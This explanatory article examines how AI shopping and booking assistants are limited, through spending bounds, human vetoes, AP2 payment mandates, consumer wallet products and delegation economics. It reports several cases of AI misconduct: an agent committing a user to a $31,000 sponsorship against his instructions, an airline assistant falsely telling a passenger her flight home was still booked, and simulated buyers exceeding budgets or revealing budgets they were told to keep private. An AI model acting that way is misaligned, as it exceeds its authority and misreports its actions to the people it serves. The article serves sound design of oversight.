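# Limits on what AI assistants can commit people to: bounded delegation and the human veto

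## What it means for an assistant to commit someone

An AI assistant, or agent, is software built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can open websites, fill in forms, write to other people and pay with a stored card. People now use such assistants to shop, book travel and negotiate, and any of these tasks can leave the user owing money or having promised something. Lawyers and economists call the user the principal. To keep the user in charge, designers limit what the assistant may agree to without asking and give the user the power to reject what it proposes.

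The payments news site PYMNTS uses the example of a user who tells an assistant to book a holiday for under $3,000 to show how much such an instruction leaves open. The user has approved a spending limit, but the assistant can still choose the airline, buy a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking her again. She might object even if the bill comes to $2,900, perhaps because her employer has not confirmed the dates or because her credit card already insures her. If she complains, there is often no record of which choices she allowed and which the assistant made alone.

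### Information, proposals and commitments

Much of what the assistant does on the way to that booking carries little risk. A list of fares is information, and the user can ignore it. A proposal, such as asking whether to pay $2,870 for a particular flight and hotel, is more specific but still binds nobody. A commitment is an act that binds the user or is hard or expensive to undo, such as a payment, an accepted offer or a promise to a third party. A promise to the hotel to arrive by Friday can be a commitment even if no money is involved. A room booking that the user can cancel free of charge until Thursday hardly counts as one before then.

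A travel writer's test in November 2026 shows the difference between preparing a purchase and committing someone to it. In AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, the writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent spent 21 minutes finding a $767 JetBlue fare, filled in the traveller's details, and then asked whether to go ahead. Until then the writer had lost only time, but one more click would have bought the ticket. To illustrate the risk of a wrong click, the article gives the example of a non-refundable ticket to LAN (Lansing, Michigan) for someone who wanted LAX.

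United Airlines set the same limit that month. According to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*, travellers may use AI tools to search and plan, but a human must make the final booking. The airline warned of "unintended purchases". It also said that passengers must declare at check-in that their bags contain no explosives, and that only a human can make this declaration, which is another commitment that involves no payment. The ban is weak evidence that assistants book badly, because United also has commercial reasons for it. An airline analyst told CBS News for *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* that the company wants to keep control of the booking process, and United's chief executive has said publicly that he does not want another middleman.

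Information can also do harm. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, asked who holds the power when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. In the Cancún test, for example, after the agent proposed a $767 flight, the writer put the same request to Google's ordinary conversational search, which found a fare $138 cheaper in under ten seconds. A traveller who had seen only the agent's proposal could have checked every detail, found no error, and approved a poor deal.

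### A bound comes before, a veto comes after

Bounded delegation gives an assistant authority to commit the user only within stated limits, such as amount, purpose, time and counterparty (the person, firm or agent on the other side of the deal). The user sets these limits before the assistant starts work, and they apply to every deal it might find. For the holiday, she might cap the total at $3,000, require refundable fares, allow flights and lodging but no extras, and rule out booking anything after Sunday. A veto is the power to stop a particular proposal from taking effect. The user exercises it later, when she can see the actual flight and its price.

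Because the bound and the veto apply at different times, the user needs different knowledge for each. She has to foresee what might go wrong to set a good bound, and notice what is wrong with a specific proposal to use a veto well. If she forgot to mention refunds, no bound protects her, but she may still spot the words "non-refundable" when the proposal arrives. If the assistant finds a fare at four in the morning and has permission to buy it without asking her, only the bound protects her.

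*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) lists "bounded scope" and "contestability" as separate conditions. Bounded scope covers spending thresholds, categories of decision and situations that call for renewed authorization. Contestability means that the user can interrupt, revise or refuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction from an engineering perspective, between an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it has, and its autonomy, which is how far its developers designed it to run without the user's involvement. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while an agent with a browser and a credit card can be designed to stop and ask at every step. On this account, autonomy is a design decision, so a more capable assistant does not have to ask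 its user less often.

In practice, designers often combine the two limits so that a person reviews only the proposals that fall outside the bound. The Legal Context Protocol, a format that the American Arbitration Association has introduced for recording the terms software agents agree to, includes an example. A company lets its agent sign contracts without human review only below a preset dollar amount. The agent finds a seller whose terms would commit the company to $25,000 a year, which is over the limit, so the software passes the deal to an employee. The agent signs only after she reads the terms, the proposed commitment and the dispute clauses, and approves the deal.

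### Saying yes, saying no in time, and cancelling

A veto comes in two basic forms. In one, prior approval, nothing happens unless the user says yes. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real ticket sold this way in November 2026. An agent run by the travel company Booked AI found a flight, and the customer confirmed the flight and fare before the agent paid. A mismatch between the payment and the approval would have blocked the payment, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval. This is a trade-press account of the companies' own demonstration, and its single booking shows that the design can work but not how often it fails.

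Under a veto window, the proposal takes effect unless the user says no within a set time. The assistant might write, "I will book this at six o'clock unless you tell me not to." If the user misses that message, the holiday is booked, whereas under prior approval it would not be, and the user might lose a good fare. The window suits cases where delay does more harm than a mistake would, but it asks more of the user than it seems to. Johnson and colleagues noticed that an old description of a machine that informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it" assumes that somebody is watching while the machine works.

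Cancelling afterwards differs from either form of veto because the commitment already exists. The user no longer decides alone, and what she gets from the airline or hotel depends on the terms of the sale. Some travellers do cancel and rebook when a fare drops, as AFAR notes, and collect a refund or a credit. But the assistant in the holiday example may have chosen a fare that doesn't allow this, in which case she would gain little by cancelling.

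These distinctions are older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, which most later writers know from the shorter version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is prior approval. At level 6 it allows her "a restricted time to veto", which is the veto window. At level 7 it acts and then informs her, and she can at best try to undo the result. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores her. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, cites a similar split by Endsley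 and Kiris in 1995, between systems that need the human to concur and systems that she can only veto. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table for "a single elemental decisive step". Booking a holiday takes dozens of steps, and the same assistant can be at level 5 for the payment and at level 10 for the choice of which hotels to show. The scale also leaves out bounds, so an assistant with $50 to spend and one with $50,000 can both be at level 7. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the idea that a system is either automated or not, and that the original paper never offered them as guidance for design.

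### Why an instruction is not enough

Both limits are needed partly because users' instructions leave things out. The holiday user never asked for a refundable fare, so an assistant that buys the cheap fixed one has followed her instructions. As Mateescu describes, an action can fit the objective that a user delegated and still conflict with what she wanted, once someone considers the wider circumstances. A longer instruction helps, but no user can list every circumstance.

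The assistant can also get wrong what the user did say. In a Korean newspaper column on consumer control over AI payments, *AI가 결제하는 시대, 소비자는 무엇을 통제할 수 있어야 하나* (2026), the law professor Park Jeong-in imagines a user who asks for a fully refundable room at no more than 300,000 won. The agent books a non-refundable one for 250,000 won. The booking would pass a check on the amount alone, even though it breaks the refund condition.

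Something like this may already have happened on a larger scale. Sebastian Heyneman, a technology start-up founder, asked an AI agent to help him get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) retells his account that the agent went against his instructions and agreed to pay roughly $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. He did not have the money. The story rests on Heyneman's word, and without the text of his instructions it is unclear whether the agent broke a clear limit or filled a gap in a vague one.

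In a better-documented case from August 2026, a passenger asked the assistant in Delta Air Lines' app to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the flight home. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reports that the assistant told her the return flight remained booked. The refund confirmation she posted lists both flights, with all 32,400 miles returned to her account. She said that the airline then refused to restore the trip and asked nearly twice as much for a new ticket home. The case shows that a cancellation can itself be costly to undo, and that an assistant's report of what it has done may be false. It is not quite a case of an agent exceeding its user's authority, because the assistant belonged to the airline.

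An assistant's commitments also affect the other party, who acts on them. A hotel that accepts a booking stops offering the room, and a conference that sells a sponsorship stops looking for a sponsor. If the user then says that her assistant had no permission, somebody loses, and it may be the party that did nothing wrong. Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert whom Burg quotes, worries that an agent can make statements during a booking that the passenger later plausibly denies having authorized. This practical difficulty exists whether or not the law holds a user to what her assistant agreed. People can also rely on what a company's assistant tells them. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's actual policy ruled out. He bought his ticket relying on that answer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded him C$650.88.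 The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* adds that agents can now commit funds and accept terms at machine speed with no human review, but that there is still no reliable record of who agreed to what.

### Two questions of fact

So both limits have a clear purpose, but they achieve it only if assistants stay within their bounds and people reject what they should. We can find out whether this happens only by observing assistants and people.

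To test whether an assistant stayed within its bounds, one must compare what it did with what the user allowed, using evidence from outside the assistant. In the Delta case, the problem showed up in the refund record but not in the chat. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) define an agent's success or compliance with rules as verifiable only if something other than the model's own account can confirm it. They reviewed work up to the end of August 2026 and concluded that the ability of AI systems to take actions has grown more convincingly than the evidence that anyone can verify those actions.

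The catch rate, the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects, measures how well a veto works. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same applies to an "approve" button, particularly if repeated requests wear down the user's attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in every 100 proposals are bad and that users reject 3 of those 5. The catch rate is 60%, and 2 bad commitments in every 100 proposals still go through. In general, the share that gets through is the share of bad proposals multiplied by one minus the catch rate, so a designer can reduce it by making bad proposals rarer or by raising the catch rate. Good bounds do the former, but they cannot remove every bad proposal. The non-refundable holiday at $2,900 breaks no limit that the user set, so only her veto could stop it.

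Ordinary commerce offers little data on either question so far. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, of which AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides.

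## How an assistant's authority is limited

A spending cap is the limit most people think of first and the easiest to check, since any payment system already records the amount of each charge. But an assistant that may spend up to $200 can still buy the wrong thing, buy from a dishonest shop, buy a month too late, or buy five times. To prevent those mistakes, the user has to set other limits too.

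### The dimensions of a bound

| What the user limits | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per deal | No purchase above $200 | One very expensive mistake |
| Total amount | No more than $1,000 altogether | Small purchases that add up |
| Item | One pair of these shoes, size 9 | Substitutes and unwanted extras |
| Counterparty | Only these two shops | Buying from a fraudulent or unreliable seller |
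| Expiry | Until six o'clock today | Buying after her plans have changed |
| Number of uses | Once | Duplicate orders |
| Reversibility | Refundable fares only | Losses that she cannot undo |
| Passing on authority | No handing the task to another agent | Spending by software she never chose |

Some of these limits can partly replace others. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the user can send back a wrong item with some trouble and perhaps pay the postage, so she can be less strict about the other limits. If the assistant's authority expires early, it has less time to place duplicate orders.

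The last row matters because assistants can give work to other assistants. Suppose the holiday assistant from the previous section asks one specialist agent to book the flights and another to book the hotel. If it gives each agent its full $3,000 limit, a user who agreed to spend $3,000 may end up owing $6,000. A safer rule would let an assistant pass on only what remains of its own limit, and would deduct each share from that limit.

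Somebody also has to enforce the bound. If the user just writes "spend no more than $200" in her request, only the assistant's obedience (discussed in the next section) prevents a $400 purchase. The alternative is a mandate, a record of the assistant's authority that others can check. A shop or digital wallet can then refuse a purchase outside it.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced one detailed design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. AP2 is a set of message formats and checks that shops, wallets and agent developers can build into their own software.

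The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent is the AI assistant that finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase. The merchant's payment processor takes the money. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent has drafted.

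The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved. The other parties may use AI to communicate, but their checks must also run on ordinary code. These rules guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an assistant will read. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this with current agents, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

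AP2 uses separate mandates for the goods and for the money. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and from whom, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and the payment companies check it. Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one particular transaction, such as one pair of shoes from one shop for $199. An open mandate sets the conditions that a later transaction must meet.

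In prior approval, the user is present when the agent is ready to buy, sees the finished order and signs the closed mandates herself. In bounded delegation, she signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones in her absence. The merchant and the payment companies receive closed mandates in both cases. When the agent has signed them, they also receive the user's open mandates and check the closed ones against them.

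Descriptions from 2025 use different names. AP2's earlier home page used "intent mandate" for the user's advance conditions and "cart mandate" for her approval of a finished order. These correspond roughly to the open and closed checkout mandates of v0.2. Both versions have a "payment mandate", but in the earlier one it was mainly used to tell the card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

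### One purchase, accepted and refused

The specification's sample files describe the purchase of a pair of gold trainers in enough detail to follow the deal from beginning to end.

1. The user asks for one pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for that shoe from a shop called Demo Merchant, and an open payment mandate for up to $200, payable only to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
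2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program that steals them cannot use them. She can now leave.
3. The agent assembles the order. The shop replies with a signed checkout for one pair at $199, with 30-day returns.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its key. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, so any later change to the order would produce a mismatch.
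5. The credential provider compares the open and closed payment mandates. The price is 19,900 cents against a maximum of 20,000, and the payee is the right one. It releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
6. The shop compares the open and closed checkout mandates, and confirms that the hash matches the order it created.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

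Suppose the shop had asked $219 for the shoes. Nothing changes until the fifth step, when the credential provider finds that the price, 21,900 cents, is over the limit of 20,000. It releases no token and sends the agent a receipt with an error, so the user is not charged and does not get the shoes.

If the shop instead has the shoes on sale for $180 and adds a $12 pair of socks, the $192 total is under the cap, so the credential provider has no reason to object. The checkout mandate still rules out the order, because the matching rule in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* says an order must contain everything the user required and nothing else. Its example allows red or blue shoes plus one pair of socks, so an order with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with only the red shoes. The same rule could have kept travel insurance out of the holiday booking.

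A weakness of this check is that the shop does it, and the shop gains from selling the extra socks. A dishonest or careless shop could skip it. The signed documents would then help the user in a dispute, since anyone who has them can repeat the comparison, but she would already have paid.

The signatures may also be less independent than they look. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one arrangement in which the mandate is signed with a credential that the user holds and an outside body issued. In another, the agent's supplier obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. This arrangement is simpler to set up, but the shop then relies on the agent's supplier for proof that the user agreed. AP2 also allows one company to play all five roles.

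### Expiry, reuse and conditions that nobody recognizes

AP2's designers recommend giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish its task, though the expiry field is optional. An hour is enough for buying a pair of shoes already in stock, but another request in the documentation, to buy shoes when their price drops below $100, could take weeks. In such a case, the documentation advises developers to notify the user and give her a way to manage her active mandates.

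An open mandate could also allow duplicate purchases, because several orders might each meet its conditions. AP2 therefore forbids the agent from presenting the same open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. For example, the agent could try again after the refusal at $219 if the shop lowered its price within the hour, but not after the purchase at $199.

This rule depends largely on the agent's developer, who must write ordinary code that controls the agent's signing key and keeps track of receipts. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification does not require them to. A compromised agent might therefore get two orders through if the developer's code is faulty and the payment companies do not check for duplicates.

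AP2's *Payment Mandate* permits repeat purchases if it includes a recurrence condition, such as once a month and at most twelve times. A separate budget condition can limit the total. The page defines six other conditions, which cover the payee, the card or account, the company that initiates the payment, the amount, the date, and a link to the matching checkout mandate.

None of these eight conditions covers refunds, nor do AP2's two conditions for checkout mandates, which cover items and merchants. The trainers' checkout includes the line "30-day returns", but v0.2 gives the user no standard way to require this. An airline could give its refundable fare a separate product code, and the mandate could then list only that code. Developers may also define new conditions. A merchant's software must treat any condition it does not recognize as failed, so an unfamiliar refundability condition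 would lead it to refuse the purchase rather than sell a non-refundable ticket.

The merchant can return different errors in such cases. An "invalid mandate" error means that the mandate does not permit the purchase, and it ends the attempt. An "unresolved constraint" error means that the software could not confirm that the purchase meets the conditions. In that case the agent may bring the user back to review the finished order herself, and a purchase refused under bounded delegation can still go ahead if she approves it.

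Even a simple cap works only if everyone reads the number in the same unit. The payment specification defines the maximum amount in cents, so the $200 cap in the trainers' mandate appears as 20,000. But a short example elsewhere on the same page gives the maximum as 100.50, which would be about one dollar. A developer who copied the example would block nearly every purchase. Reading 20,000 as dollars would raise the cap a hundredfold.

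AP2 does not currently cover passing mandates from one agent to another. It also applies only where both sides have adopted it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared format for exchanging orders between agents and shops, AP2's checks are switched on only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

### Limits in current products

Consumer products offer fewer kinds of limit than AP2. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for a limited group of paying subscribers in the United States. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card before every purchase, and approves it with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users set limits on spending, product categories and time periods, but in the first version they can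 only approve or veto each purchase.

OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how the card network issues a substitute card number after each approval, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Each approval also creates a record, missing in the holiday example, of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The record does not prove that the purchase went through. OpenAI tells customers to also check the retailer's confirmation.

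The card companies have described broader limits than the wallet now offers. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported on a plan to let users cap spending, restrict merchants and decide when the agent must ask for approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments). According to Fortune (2026), Visa expected people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first, which fits the wallet's cautious limits. In the same article, Mastercard gave an example of wider authority, in which a coffee shop lets an agent buy services from web and advertising providers for a launch campaign.

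Walmart's approach is closer to bounded delegation. On October 21 it announced Agent Profiles, which it planned to launch within a month. A customer would register each AI assistant as a separate profile in her Walmart account, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. She could require approval for every purchase, or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compared this to adding an authorized user to a credit card.

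Two other features reduce the harm from a mistake. The customer can withdraw an assistant's access at any time and see its purchases separately from her own, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. And iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*, an Argentine report, notes that the normal returns policy still applies when an assistant gets an order wrong. A $200 limit is much less risky for returnable groceries than for airline tickets. The press reports do not specify whether the limit applies to each order, each month or the whole life of the profile. If it applies to each order, an assistant could spend $2,000 over ten orders.

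### Bounds for an assistant that negotiates

A shopping assistant mostly accepts or declines a shop's price. A negotiating assistant can also offer concessions, and a careless offer may bind the user once the other side accepts it. The limits on its authority therefore have to cover everything it might concede, including delivery dates, exclusivity and payment terms.

*GAIA* (2025), a design for assistants that screen and negotiate with other businesses, adds a limit on timing. It separates information gathering from bargaining, and the assistant may not start bargaining until it has enough of the facts it needs. It may then make commitments only within explicit limits, and must refer anything else to the human it works for. A second AI system can criticize the assistant's drafts, and the human can correct it along the way. *GAIA* also includes a plan for testing the design, but the plan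 doesn't show that assistants built this way make fewer unwanted commitments.

Suppose a purchasing manager authorizes an assistant to buy 5,000 units at up to $12 each, with delivery within 30 days. A supplier offers $11.50, but only if the company buys from nobody else for two years. This offer would pass a check on price, quantity and date. Under a design like GAIA's, the assistant should still refer it to the manager, because she never gave it authority to accept exclusivity. The limit works here only if the assistant may not accept any term the manager did not mention. AP2's rule for matching items also forbids whatever is not mentioned, which is easier to apply to a list of goods than to the text of a contract.

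### How tight a cap should be

A low spending cap blocks some purchases the user would have wanted, and a high one allows waste. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades without AI in mind. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström considered a principal who must rely on a better-informed agent with somewhat different aims. The principal cannot use pay to align the agent's aims with their own, so they decide in advance which actions the agent may take. A spending cap is a simple rule of this kind.

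Suppose that the right amount to spend on some task, r, could be anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The assistant can find out r, but the user cannot. Without a cap, the assistant would always spend $200 more than r, perhaps because it overrates quality or because its maker earns commission. The user sets a cap c, so the assistant spends r + 200 or c, whichever is smaller. Her loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and r.

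The cap makes a difference only when r + 200 is more than c, which means that r is more than c − 200. In all those cases the assistant spends exactly c. When losses are squared errors, the best single amount to spend across a range of cases is the average of the right amounts in that range. Here the range runs from c − 200 to 1,000, so its average is (c − 200 + 1,000) / 2, or (c + 800) / 2. Setting c equal to this average gives c = 800. (Moving the cap also moves the lower end of the range, but this has no effect on the result, because at that point the assistant spends c with or without the cap.)

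With a cap of $800, the assistant still overspends by the full $200 whenever the right amount is below $600, which is 60% of the time. The squared error in those cases is 40,000. In the other 40%, it spends $800 when the right amount is between $600 and $1,000, and the average squared error is 200² / 3, or about 13,333. The overall average is 0.6 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 13,333, or about 29,333. The square root of that, about $171, is the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

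| Rule | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Always spend exactly $500 | $289 |
| Cap of $500 | $237 |
| Cap of $600 | $200 |
| Cap of $700 | $178 |
| Cap of $800 | $171 |
| Cap of $900 | $176 |
| Cap of $1,000 | $186 |
| No cap | $200 |

Any cap between $700 and $900 is nearly as good as the best one, so the user does not need to find the exact figure. But a $600 cap is no better than having no cap, and a $500 cap is clearly worse. A $500 cap is still better than telling the assistant to spend exactly $500 every time, because the assistant can spend less on small tasks.

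The same derivation shows that if the assistant wants to spend b dollars too much, the best cap is 1,000 − b dollars, as long as b is no more than 500. An assistant that wants to overspend by $50 should have a cap of $950. At b = 500 the best cap is $500, but the assistant would spend $500 every time, so the user might as well choose the amount herself.

*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) derives the best rules for problems of this form, with equally likely cases and squared losses. When the bias is constant and upward, as it is here, no other set of permitted amounts does better than a simple cap. With other kinds of bias, the best rule may leave a gap, such as allowing a cheap option and an expensive one but nothing between them. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the analysis to many other distributions and shows that an unbroken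 range of permitted choices is best when the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's.

The $800 figure depends on several assumptions, some of them unlikely to hold for a real shopper. It assumes that she knows the size of the assistant's bias, that the bias is the same for every task, that the assistant knows the right amount exactly, and that she is making one purchase and cannot be reached for a question. If she could be reached, a lower cap would do less harm, since the assistant could ask before going over it; a later section covers when it should. Squared error also counts spending $200 too little as just as bad as spending $200 too much. Someone who could easily do without the purchase but cannot afford an overdraft should choose a lower cap.

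### Bad choices inside the limits

The $800 cap in this example corrects only the larger purchases. Real caps also do nothing to improve the assistant's choices below the limit. An $800 cap would have allowed the overpriced $767 fare to Cancún.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives the harsher example of an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, but Wagman argues that authorizing an agent to spend money does not authorize it to exercise judgment.

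A better mandate would have prevented some of this. Dates are easy to check, so it could have ruled out the wrong weekend. Wagman therefore wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the compromises the user would accept, and when the agent must ask first, such as before buying anything non-refundable. But the family would also have had to foresee that an airline's agent might offer something in exchange for the bags, and each added condition takes time to write and read.

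Other wishes are hard to put into a form that software can check. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The credential provider can check the price limit, but v0.2 has no standard condition for "close to the main stage", and two people might disagree about which rows it covers. AP2 lets a merchant require the user to return and confirm if the merchant is unsure about such a request. A mandate for a pair of shoes can name the product code, but someone planning a holiday usually does not yet know which flight or hotel she wants.

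The agent also drafts the mandate. If it mishears "size 9" as "size 8" and the user signs without noticing, the shop will approve an order for the wrong shoes because it matches the mandate. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of her request and get her approval before it buys in her absence, so the limits that apply while she is away still depend on her checking carefully at the start.

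AP2's documentation accepts that an agent may choose badly, through its own error or because somebody has manipulated it, and promises only that the conditions will limit the damage. In the trainers example, a correctly enforced mandate limits the worst outcome to one purchase of the named shoe for up to $200. A mandate for a $5,000 holiday could still allow a booking that ruins the holiday.

### Permitted deals that add up

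Deals that a user would accept individually can also add up to something she doesn't want. If she allows purchases of up to $200, she may be happy with each of ten $190 orders but unhappy to have spent $1,900 in total. A cap on individual deals, however low, cannot prevent this.

AP2's budget condition limits total spending under a mandate. Before each payment, the credential provider adds the new amount to what has already been spent and refuses the payment if the total exceeds the budget. Suppose a user allows up to twelve monthly orders of up to $100 each, with a budget of $1,000. If every order costs $100, the budget runs out after the tenth. Without a budget, the orders could total $1,200. But v0.2 does not require her to set a budget or a maximum number of purchases when she allows repeat purchases. She could sign a mandate that caps each purchase at $200 but allows new purchases on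 demand, with no limit on the total and no expiry date.

Enforcing a budget also requires keeping a running total of spending, which is harder than checking one price. Farigate, a small vendor, makes software that checks AP2 mandates. According to its documentation, the software records budget and recurrence conditions but does not yet enforce them. A user of such a system could sign a $1,000 budget and see it in the record, but that check would not stop the assistant from exceeding it.

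Limits for individual payees don't cap total spending if more payees can be added. Dakota, a payments company, lets each approved payee have its own budget. If an agent may pay each of three suppliers $500 a month, it can spend $1,500 a month. Adding a fourth supplier with the same limit raises this to $2,000, although nobody has changed any of the amounts. According to its documentation, Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the total spend or the number of payments, before anyone can add a payee. It applies the same rule to replacing a payee, because the new one starts with an unspent budget.

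The reverse problem appears when a single plan needs several sellers. AP2's rule for items does not allow an agent to split one open checkout mandate across several checkouts, because its designers have not settled how to prevent duplicate orders. The $3,000 holiday, with flights from an airline and a room from a hotel, therefore seems to need separate mandates. Suppose the user allows $1,800 for flights and $1,200 for the hotel. AP2 would block a $1,900 flight even if a $900 room brought the total to $2,800. If she allows $2,000 and $1,500 for flexibility, the agent could spend $3,500. It could also buy the flights and then find no hotel, with every purchase still within its authority.

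A total kept by one company also leaves out spending through other companies. Someone who gives one assistant a $500 budget in a digital wallet and another a $500 limit at a supermarket has authorized $1,000, and neither company necessarily sees both. Promises are even harder to count. An assistant that manages a freelancer's email could accept four small jobs, each within the hours and fees she allows for one job, and leave her with more work than she can finish by Friday. To prevent that, her limit would have to cover all the hours she has already promised, including any she agreed to without telling the assistant.

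## Whether assistants stay within their limits

Suppose the holiday user caps her trip at $3,000 and tells her assistant to ask before it pays. If the assistant spends $3,200, it exceeds her stated limit. If it buys a non-refundable fare for $2,900, it breaks no stated limit but misjudges what she would have told it if the subject had come up. If it pays $2,900 for exactly the trip she wanted without asking, the purchase does her no harm this time, but she had no chance to veto it. A model that rarely fails in one of these ways may often fail in another, so each needs its own test.

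A limit can be an instruction, which depends on the model following it, or it can be enforced by a separate system that the model cannot change, such as a wallet that checks AP2 mandates. The main tests cover instructed limits, in simulations or in developers' trials of their own products. The evidence from real purchases consists of individual cases, which don't show how often assistants exceed their limits.

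### Budgets in simulated bargaining

The most direct evidence on budgets comes from a simulation with no real money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played the buyer against all nine models, including itself, over 50 products and at five budgets, for a total of 2,250 negotiations per buyer. The buyer's prompt included its budget and an instruction to reject any offer above it, but no separate check prevented the buyer from accepting one.

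The highest budget was 20% above the retail price, and the lowest was 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford would mean a loss for the seller, so the buyer should normally have walked away.

| Buyer | Out-of-budget rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
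| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

(The paper's text puts GPT-3.5 above 10% as well, which does not match its own table of results.)

All the violations occurred at the three budgets below the retail price. The lack of violations at the two higher budgets proves little, because a buyer could have exceeded those budgets only by paying more than the retail price. If the averages weight all five budgets equally, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 20% of the negotiations at the three lower budgets, and o4-mini in about 5%.

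These models are old for late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants people use now. But they show that skill at bargaining does not guarantee that an assistant keeps to its limits. The strongest bargainer overall, o3, went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. The merchants' assistants were also barred from selling below wholesale cost. They did so at rates from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B, mostly when the buyer had very little to spend.

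Some buyers overpaid without breaking any limit. When the budget was well above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail, including GPT-4o-mini, the model that stayed within budget most reliably. This often happened after the buyer told the seller its budget when asked, although its instructions were to keep the budget private unless necessary. If the buyer had a $1,200 budget for a $1,000 laptop, a seller who learned the budget could ask for $1,150 and get it.

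Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with bigger budgets bargained less. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with little money can only accept low prices. But an assistant told it can spend up to $1,200 may also treat $1,200 as an acceptable price. A user could perhaps avoid this by giving the assistant a lower target and setting the higher cap only in the payment system.

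### Offers the user would not have chosen

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shoppers cannot rely on AI assistants to compare several offers before buying. Few shoppers think to ask for this, because they assume that any sensible assistant would do it. In the study's simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, AI assistants received customers' requests for restaurant meals or building contractors, and other AI agents answered for the businesses. Each assistant had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The researchers ran each experiment five times. They did not report how often assistants exceeded their budgets, so their results concern the quality of the assistants' choices.

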